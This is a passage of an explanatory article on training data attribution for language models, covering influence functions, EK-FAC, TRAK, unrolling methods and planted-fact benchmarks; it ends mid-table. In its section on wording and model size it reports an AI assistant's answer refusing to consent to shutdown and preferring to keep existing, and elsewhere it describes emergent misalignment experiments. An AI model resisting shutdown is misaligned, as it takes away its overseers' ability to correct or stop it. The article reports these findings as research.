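The regression has one weight, so its Hessian is a single number. The language model GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. That matrix is too large to store or invert in practice.

Grosse and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the weights. Unlike the true Hessian, G never has negative curvature. They then add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, because a direction with no curvature would make inversion impossible. The influence becomes

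−∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₘ

where I is the identity matrix, so that λI adds λ to each direction.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates G in a way that makes this computable for large language models. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix. It then estimates two matrices for each layer, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. If inputs and gradients were independent, multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other would reproduce the layer's part of G.

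A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has four million weights, so its part of G has 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions given by these matrices but uses actual gradients to measure the curvature along each one.

After this preparation, the method multiplies a query's gradient by the inverse matrix once and compares the result with each training example's gradient. Computing gradients for an entire pre-training corpus would still take as much computation as pre-training did. To reduce this, Grosse and colleagues either used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages per query or scanned a larger, unfiltered sample for many queries at once, which requires compressing the query gradients to fit in memory. The keyword search takes less computation but misses passages that share few words with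 the query.

The researchers applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, considering only the weights in MLP layers. An older method, LiSSA, approximates the inverse Hessian through repeated multiplication and can need thousands of steps for every query. EK-FAC matched LiSSA's accuracy in much less time, and both were more accurate than comparing gradients without the Hessian. However, the researchers measured accuracy against a quantity other than the result of retraining, and this choice is central to the dispute described below.

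### Random projections in TRAK

TRAK, from the same paper as the linear datamodeling score, shortens the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by a random matrix. This reduces millions of numbers to at most a few tens of thousands, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients that make up influence estimates.

TRAK then treats the network as a linear classifier whose inputs are these shortened gradients. For one trained model, its score is

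φ(query) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(example) × (1 − p)

Here φ is a shortened gradient and Φ is the table of shortened gradients for all training examples. The product ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The model assigns probability p to the correct answer on the training example, so an example it already predicts with near certainty scores close to zero.

TRAK's central assumption is that the network behaves like a linear model for small changes around its trained weights. TRAK averages over several trained models, so its score depends less on the random choices in any one training run. Park and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained on the large image collection ImageNet and to language models such as BERT.

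### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do without the Hessian. They start from the trained weights and take many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise, while a restoring force keeps the weights near their starting point. At every step, they record the loss on each training example and each query. The influence is the negative covariance across these records

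−Cov(loss on the example, output)

The covariance between an example's loss and a query's loss is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. In that case, giving the example more weight should lower both.

The Bayesian version agrees with the ordinary influence function to a first approximation in a model with a single, well-defined minimum. In the three-point regression, without the restoring force, the two agree exactly. The sampled slopes have a variance of 1/28, and the influence of the third point is again 0.67. The Bayesian version avoids inverting the Hessian, but it still measures the effect of a tiny change in a training point's weight, so it is off by the same factor of 2.8 when used to predict the effect of removing the point.

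Its accuracy depends on how well the random steps explore the surrounding weights, which is known to be difficult for deep networks. Researchers also have to choose the strength of the restoring force, which partly defines the result, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that no rigorous theory exists for choosing it.

On CIFAR-10, their Bayesian method matched EK-FAC on the linear datamodeling score, and both consistently beat TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster, because the network had only two million parameters. On a small language model, Pythia-14M, the Bayesian method was less accurate than EK-FAC. On the largest Pythia models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC in a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. That test did not measure accuracy, because retraining such large models would have taken too much compute. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues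 (2026) list a model size of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens among the method's limits.

### Following the training run

The methods so far work mainly from finished models. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Suppose one gradient step uses a training example. To a first approximation, it lowers the loss on a query by

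learning rate × ∇ℓ(query) · ∇ℓ(example)

TracIn adds up these products over the saved checkpoints. It doesn't require a Hessian or assume that training has converged. Its scores are a coarse version of the sum in Domingos's theorem and share the drawback that they can keep growing after the model has stopped changing.

This happens because TracIn credits a step with its immediate effect and ignores what later training does to it. Unrolling methods follow the effect through every later step. If leaving an example out of step t shifts the weights slightly, the next step starts from a different place and computes a slightly different gradient. This multiplies the shift by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate. After the last step, the estimated change in the query's loss is

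η ∇ℓ(query) · (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) ∇ℓ(example)

with one factor for each remaining step.

In the three-point regression, a learning rate of 0.01 makes each factor 1 − 0.01 × 28 = 0.72. After ten more steps, less than 4% of the original shift remains. If the example is missing from every step of a long run, what remains of the individual shifts adds up to

0.01 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 1/28

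times its gradient. This is the inverse Hessian from the influence function, so unrolling and the influence function agree when a model has a single minimum and training has settled there. TracIn in effect replaces each 0.72 with 1, and its sum has no limit.

Full unrolling requires information from every step of training. SOURCE, the method from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, needs only a few checkpoints because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as if they had a stable average within each segment.

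MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, replays the training run and applies the chain rule backwards through every update. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, apart from rounding. The method avoids approximating the Hessian but still assumes that a derivative can predict the effect of removing an example. In the regression, an exact derivative still gives −0.67.

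Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence, which tracks how removing a training example changes the running averages as well as the weights.

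### A comparison on language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared several of these methods on the same task. They also tested TrackStar, which compares projected gradients and was built for pre-training data. They continued training three language models on 512 short Wikipedia passages, using each passage once, in 16 updates. They then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages. The scores below are rank correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

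| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion | Time on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 | too large | too large | 19 minutes |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | too large | too large | 21 minutes |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | too large | 14 minutes |
| AdamW-influence, sample of weights | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 28 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 17 seconds |
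| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 34 seconds |

"Too large" means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test machine had. SOURCE took almost eight hours on Qwen2.5 to reach 0.275, so following the training run does not guarantee a better estimate.

The task suits unrolling methods. The run was short, the learning rate was low, and Liu and colleagues had switched off the sources of randomness that made leave-one-out effects hard to measure in other experiments. The actual changes came from leaving a passage out of a particular update, and AdamW-influence estimates the effect of that omission, whereas EK-FAC ignores when the model saw a passage. Three of the five people who made this comparison also helped to develop AdamW-influence.

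### The case against influence functions

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the first broad challenge in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with a tiny network trained on flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

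Larger image classifiers gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which is much deeper. On CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network reached 0.63 for both the highest-loss image and a median-loss image, while ResNet-50 reached 0.36 and 0.09 respectively. Each figure comes from a single test image and the 40 training images with the highest estimates, so differences between networks are uncertain.

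On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. To save time, Basu and colleagues removed an image and continued from the trained weights for two more passes through the data, rather than retraining from scratch. When they did the same without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The extra training could therefore hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million, and even a perfect estimate of that effect might have correlated poorly with the results.

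Epifano and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier checks in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, first on models with a convex loss (one without separate valleys), then on deeper networks and more complex data. They concluded that the validation procedures may cause the observed fragility. The noise that Nguyen and colleagues measured in leave-one-out effects supports this concern. But random variation cannot explain the flower results, because every training step in that experiment used all the data and retraining started from the same weights.

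Li and colleagues (2025) reported similar trouble in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* Influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They gave three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in the model's behaviour.

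### The proximal Bregman response function

According to Grosse and colleagues, *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the gap between influence functions and retraining into five sources of error and finds that three of them dominate. Those three arise because many different sets of neural network weights fit the data equally well, and because developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

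Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the weights at the end of training. The PBRF gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(outputᵢ(θ), outputᵢ(θₛ)) + ε ℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training examples. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output has moved. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The second term increases or decreases example m's effect on the model, depending on the sign of ε. The third term penalises changes in the weights, and the damping λ sets the strength of that penalty.

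The PBRF therefore describes a model that keeps its current behaviour as far as possible while one example counts for slightly more or less. Retraining without the example gives a model that may have developed differently from the start. Unlike the original definition, the PBRF still makes sense when the loss has many minima or training stopped early.

In the three-point regression, removing the third point in full, with λ set to zero, gives a PBRF change of −1.89, the same as refitting. The influence function still gives −0.67, because it is a straight-line approximation to the PBRF, as it is to retraining. Using the PBRF as the target instead of retraining therefore does not remove the leverage error.

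Grosse and colleagues checked the accuracy of EK-FAC by comparing its estimates with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. Agreement shows that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well, but it is not direct evidence of what retraining would do. The researchers say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they ultimately want to understand. They also expect influence functions to miss major non-linear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network.

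### Numerical error, non-convexity and a mismatched question

A poor match with retraining can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Numerical error is the difference between the formula's exact value and the value a computer can feasibly calculate. More computation or a better approximation can reduce it. In the flower network, an approximate inverse Hessian gave only slightly lower correlations than the exact one, although the gap grew with depth. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a compressed version of EK-FAC did slightly better than the full version on GPT-2 (0.699 against 0.664) but worse on the 7-billion-parameter model (0.303 against 0.402). Numerical error therefore seems to matter more in larger models, but it cannot explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.51 in a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly.

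The loss is non-convex, with many valleys and flat regions. Retraining without one example may lead to a different valley, which a derivative taken in the first valley cannot predict. Flat directions also make the inverse Hessian extremely large or undefined, so the influence estimate depends on how much damping the researcher adds. Weight decay curves the loss in these directions, which may explain why it helped the flower network so much.

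The path of training bends even within one valley, as the straight-line error in the convex regression suggests. Deng and colleagues found that, after they corrected for the optimiser, most of the remaining error on a handwritten digit task came from treating the path as straight. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the example was used. For one digit classifier, the estimates' correlation with retraining results fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.09 at 0.001. For examples used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

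Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, how large the error will be for each example. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors on two small classifiers, so it could indicate which scores to distrust. They have not tested it on a language model.

Even a perfectly calculated influence estimate can measure the wrong effect. If a model was trained with AdamW, a formula for plain gradient descent estimates the effect of removing an example from a training run that never took place. On GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate tested, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84. There is the same kind of mismatch between the PBRF and retraining. The third cause given by Li and colleagues is another example if the researcher cares about behaviour but measures changes in the weights.

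The right question depends on the use. The PBRF may be close to what a developer needs if they want to adjust a finished model by training it a little more on one document. If they want to find out whether a model would still state a fact correctly had it never been trained on two particular documents, they need the effect of removing both, and adding the local estimates for each document can miss almost all of that effect.

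## What gradient studies of language models have found

The largest studies of influence in language models report which training documents score highly for a given answer, but nobody has checked their main findings by removing those documents and pre-training the model again. In other experiments, mostly on smaller models, researchers did change the training data and measure the result.

### How widely influence is spread

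Grosse and colleagues ran the first large study, on models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They studied answers from an AI assistant, along with simple facts and famous quotations. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million training sequences and estimated how adding another copy of each to the training data would change the log-probability of the answer. The assistant had also been fine-tuned, but the scores cover only pre-training.

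A score of 1 means that the extra copy would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 11%, were rare. For the eight answers the researchers plotted, no sequence scored above 1. A score of 1 is small compared with the improbability of a whole answer, so they concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences together.

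In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was concentrated in a small share of the data, but 1% of the sequences searched is still tens of thousands. The percentages are also crude, because they leave out negative scores and include many small positive ones that may be noise.

The researchers found no clear case of the model copying a whole sentence from the training data, apart from famous passages. To check that their method could detect copying, they had the model complete six well-known texts, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The highest-scoring training sequences always contained the exact passage. The lack of such matches for ordinary answers is therefore some evidence against word-for-word copying, although the model could have memorised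 text in subtler ways.

### Wording, meaning and model size

The highest-scoring sequences changed with the size of the model. In one conversation, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with this answer but were otherwise unrelated. One was about a coalition government that had lost its majority. For the largest model, the top sequences included a scene from a science fiction novel in which a computer asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

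A school maths problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. A top sequence for the smallest model was a legal document about clips on a lift cable, while top sequences for the largest model worked through other maths problems. Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences that scored highest for the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

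These examples make the scores look somewhat cleaner than they are. The researchers usually skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether that influence was an error or a real effect. Some of the published examples ranked second, third or fourth. However, paid reviewers who read the top sequences for seven queries judged most of them relevant.

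The shutdown answer also raises the question of whether the model was imitating characters or planning to protect itself. The top sequences were mostly fiction about lifelike machines, which supports imitation. Grosse and colleagues call this only weak evidence against planning, because a model might learn to plan from so many examples that none of them would stand out.

### Influence and word order

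Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the top sequences, the words of the question nearly always came before the words of the answer. They tested this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They wrote variations of the sentence and estimated how much training on each one would raise the model's probability of producing the name.

Rewordings scored highly when they kept the name at the end, but the score fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the phrase about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same effect. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one English text followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116. In the opposite order, the pair scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

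The proposed explanation is that a transformer's lower layers represent the text it has already read, while its upper layers prepare its predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change how the model reads the name, but not how it predicts it. This finding is limited to influence estimates, which measure small changes around the finished weights, so a model could still learn to reverse a fact through larger changes during training.

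### Facts and procedures

If most answers draw on many documents, the kind of document may matter more than any single one. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents behind factual answers with those behind mathematical reasoning. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pre-training documents of 512 tokens each for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

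Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The researchers chose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time. They divided each score by the answer's total negative log-probability to make answers of different lengths comparable.

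For each pair of questions, the researchers then measured how closely the influence scores of all 5 million documents on one question correlated with their scores on the other. Scores were often similar for two questions of the same mathematical type, so a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Superficial similarity between the maths questions could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths problems but required no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, although some of the original effect seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

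The researchers also searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answers themselves.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the slope problems, the top documents often explained how to calculate a slope instead. Code or equations for doing so appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times more common among the most influential documents than in the training data overall.

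Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying general procedures, rather than simply retrieving answers. The evidence is strongest for arithmetic, where they searched a random part of the document sample and found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 problems in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps, so the answers may be missing from the top documents partly because they are rare in the sample.

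Redundancy could also explain the arithmetic result. A step such as 7 − 4 = 3 probably occurs in many documents, and an estimate from the finished model can give each of them a low score even if the model learned the step from them.

The documents were also only a random sample of the training data, so if the models relied on a few rare documents for reasoning, the sample could have missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they did find were relevant and had similar effects across problems of the same type. But contrary to their expectations, the top documents in the larger model held a greater share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. They suggest that this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, and that noise may also be responsible. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the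 top document was unrelated to the question.

The scores were tested by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy when it was fine-tuned again without the highest-scoring examples than when the same number were removed at random. This supports the scoring method but does not confirm the conclusion about pre-training.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to an intervention on pre-training. It trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before the usual language, code or mathematics, and the abstract data improved the later training. However, "procedural" refers here to how the data were made, so the result doesn't show that documents explaining a method teach models to reason.

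### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

In the Command R study, the top documents for a factual question often contained the answer, but for many questions they did not. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) examined this gap in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all 365 million passages, rather than a sample, for each of 5,415 facts.

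TrackStar compresses the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers and stores it for reuse in later queries. It also gives less weight to gradient directions that many of the queries share, such as those for the wording of the question, and scales all gradients to the same length. Without this scaling, long and irrelevant passages tended to rank first because they had large gradients.

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. They measured how often each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact, as judged by a separate language model. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose after they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

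| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top 10 | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Gradient products without scaling or other query correction | 1.5% | +0.04% |

Word search was much better at finding documents that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding documents that make the model more likely to produce that fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the model producing it by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

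Some of the influential passages supported a good guess. When the model said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which the model may have linked to Ethiopia. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages were noise, such as the top one for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

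The extra training step does change the model, but it doesn't test what would happen if a passage were removed from the training data. It is close to what gradient methods estimate, which gives them an advantage over word search, although unscaled gradients still did poorly. The step also starts from a model that has finished training, so a passage that taught the model a common fact early on may have little left to add. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most frequent facts. Their results therefore don't show that passages stating a fact were unimportant when the model first learned it.

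As models grew and trained for longer, the two kinds of evidence overlapped more, with more of TrackStar's top passages stating the fact. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models depend less on shared wording. The study also gives a reason to distrust small tests. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it searched for the right sentence among about 300 alternatives, but only 0.001 among 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first.

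### Removing and suppressing toxic text

A direct test of influence scores is to change the data they identify and retrain the model. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this for toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score every document by its average influence on a set of toxic sentences. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

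Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. The scores therefore did little to separate the documents that made the model toxic from those that helped it predict text.

Coalson and colleagues identified two problems. Common words and punctuation raised the scores of harmless documents, and a single score for a long document could hide a short toxic passage. They made several changes:

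1. They subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic sentences, so that ordinary words counted for less.
2. They scored each token separately, which is possible because the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens.
3. They gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and selected these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.
4. They trained the model to avoid the selected tokens instead of deleting them.

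For the last step, they changed the training loss to

−Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

with λ set to 1. The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, as usual. The second penalises it for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

Matlin and colleagues report that this approach cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters without a large loss of fluency. The small model's scores also worked for training larger models, which saved computation. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M, compared with 145 hours for a billion-parameter model without the same shortcuts.

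The larger effect does not prove that the selected tokens caused most of the original toxicity. Deleting a token removes one source of learning, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid similar words wherever else they appear. Coalson and colleagues chose the penalty because a model could still learn from toxic text that remained after deletion. Because the penalty also counteracts learning from that remaining text, it can work where deletion fails, but it can't measure how much the model depended on the selected tokens.

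Matlin and colleagues add that the tests on larger models reused the same tokens from the same text collection. It is therefore unclear whether the selection rule would work on new data, or whether a simple toxicity classifier would do as well when the comparison includes the computation needed for the influence scores.

### Speeding up and delaying an attention head

Influence functions can also trace the training of one component of a network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. They replaced the usual output in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head does this, and considered only that head's weights.

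The study used Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters and scored all the training data from the period in which these heads emerge. It then repeated that part of the training with the same settings and random seeds. One version blocked the updates from high-scoring samples, which made up at most 10% of the data, and another inserted extra copies of such samples.

Blocking the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, while adding copies of the samples made the heads appear sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. The results also held for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents, because the researchers predicted which samples would matter and then confirmed the prediction by changing the training.

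The samples mainly affected when the induction heads developed, and the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Even when the researchers blocked 95% of samples at random, the heads developed to some extent. No small group of samples was necessary for the heads to form, because much of the remaining text contains patterns that also reward copying.

Chen and colleagues used influence scores to find data that speeds up or slows down the formation of induction heads once it is under way. They did not use the scores to predict from the finished weights whether a head would exist without certain data. This difference helps reconcile their results with the warning by Grosse and colleagues that influence functions cannot model how induction heads form.

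Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. A search for texts about reasoning or pattern recognition would probably have missed them. Similar data, generated by programs that a language model wrote, sped up the formation of induction heads in models of several sizes.

In-context learning, the ability to use examples and patterns in the prompt, strengthened and weakened along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. The data affected both, but repetitive text might also have improved in-context learning through other components. They inspected the top samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the causal result covers only the small models.

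### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

Coalson and colleagues averaged over many toxic sentences because influence on one sentence depends heavily on its exact words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem by replacing the test sentence with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations, or from a feature that another network has extracted. The influence formula then estimates how each training example affects that concept inside the model.

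They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths. They then removed either the most or the least influential examples, fine-tuned the model again, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were.

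Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a small subset chosen by influence produced about 10%. Every example in the subset was also in the full dataset, so the other examples must have diluted or counteracted its effect. This confirms that influence scores can identify training data that produce a trait, but not that these examples explain any particular answer from the original model.

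In their online summary, Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence consistently outperformed standard influence functions on these datasets, but in the paper's abstract they claim only "comparable performance". The method's advantage in accuracy may therefore be modest.

The reported speed-up of more than 20 times comes from two approximations of the method, which compare training examples with the concept direction and need no gradients. They performed about as well as influence functions in many of the tests. In an experiment on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, the researchers used one of the approximations to select the safest 5% of the data. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full collection and had a much lower "evil" score.

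These approximations become less reliable when the training examples differ greatly from the test situations. They use only the model's activations before fine-tuning, so they can predict the effect of data in advance but cannot account for how fine-tuning changes the model. The full gradient version is more reliable when training and test situations differ, but it is slower.

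## Searching the training text, and tests with planted facts

Chang and colleagues compared methods for tracing facts to training text and found that a plain word search was far more likely than a gradient method to find passages that state the fact. Such searches take little computation because they rank training text by its resemblance to the output, without using gradients. A passage that resembles the output may be its source, but resemblance alone does not show that the passage affected the model.

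### Exact spans, shared words and similar representations

OLMoTrace, a tool that the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for stretches that also occur word for word in a model's output. Readers can check these matches themselves. Longer and rarer matches are more informative. "On the other hand" occurs in a huge number of documents, while an unusual sentence of 20 words may occur in only one. Exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and requires the complete training text, which most commercial developers do not publish.

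BM25 only requires shared words, in any order. Each word of the query adds to a document's score

rarity × frequency factor

The usual measure of rarity is ln((D − d + 0.5)/(d + 0.5)), where D is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 2,500 documents, a word found in 50 of them has a rarity of 3.9, and a word found in half of them has a rarity of 0. The frequency factor grows with the number of times the word occurs in the document, up to a limit. With common settings and a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.9 for five and never more than 2.5, so a single rare word can outweigh many common ones. The factor is lower for longer documents.

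Representation similarity compares activations instead of words. Researchers run the output and each training text through a network, take a list of numbers from each run, and rank the texts by the angle between their lists and the output's. The numbers can come from the model under study, for example its last layer at the last token, or from a separate model built to compare texts by meaning. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the output. But two texts can have similar representations because they share a topic or a format, and a reader can't tell which of these produced the match.

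### What a match shows

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, comes with a search of its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. A separate model converts each of about 11 billion chunks of training text into a list of 1,024 numbers, and an index stores a compressed version of each list.
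2. When a user wants to trace a passage that Steerling wrote, the software averages Steerling's own internal representation over the passage.
3. A small trained network translates this average into the number system of the separate model, because the two models represent text differently.
4. The search returns the chunks with the most similar lists.

Madsen and colleagues say they do not estimate the effect of removing a training example, because the calculation would be intractable at their scale. They call the search a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". The ranking depends on the separate model and the translation step as well as on Steerling.

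They tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks it already contained, and the top ten results included the chunk itself 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression and approximate search lose little compared with an exact search of the same index. The test doesn't show whether a retrieved chunk influenced an output.

A long and unusual exact match is stronger evidence than a similar representation. It shows that the training data contained the text, so the model could have memorised it. But the model might have written the same words without that document, because other documents may contain them or they may have come from the prompt. In the image generators that Dai and Gifford tested, removing the most similar training image often left the match intact.

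If a search shows that the complete training data do not contain a sentence, the model did not copy it whole from there. It may still have learned the content from a paraphrase, or the method from documents about other subjects.

### Facts with a known source

Nobody has a complete list of the web pages that state where Marie Curie was born, so researchers can't tell exactly which pages a search should find. They can avoid this problem by inventing facts, writing documents that state them, and fine-tuning a model on those documents. If the model then answers a question about an invented fact correctly, it must have learned the fact from the planted documents.

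Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on two types of invented facts.

The first task uses invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. The researchers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the function names and the values, so neither could have occurred in pre-training. A language model wrote documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions, such as "The output of f2(67) is", use a phrase and a range of inputs that the researchers kept out of these documents, so the model has to apply the fact instead of continuing a sentence it has seen.

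The second task uses invented rules for sorting objects. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. The question might use the word "valise", which never appears in the training documents, and combine properties in a way that the examples did not.

To vary redundancy, the researchers wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact. For the functions, but not the sorting rules, they also made versions of the dataset that include one look-alike for each real document. A look-alike has the same format as the test question and ends with the right value, but it is about a different function.

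The measure is recall, which for a fact with 50 documents is the share of them ranked in the top 50. A random ranking of the function documents would score 0.02 without look-alikes and 0.01 with them.

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact, not how much each one mattered. With 50 redundant documents, even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out effects might give them all scores close to zero. CATT establishes which documents could have taught the fact, but not how to divide the credit between them.

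### The effect of redundancy and look-alikes

These are the results with 50 facts. The averages in the last two columns cover different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents per fact | Functions with look-alikes, average | Sorting rules, average |
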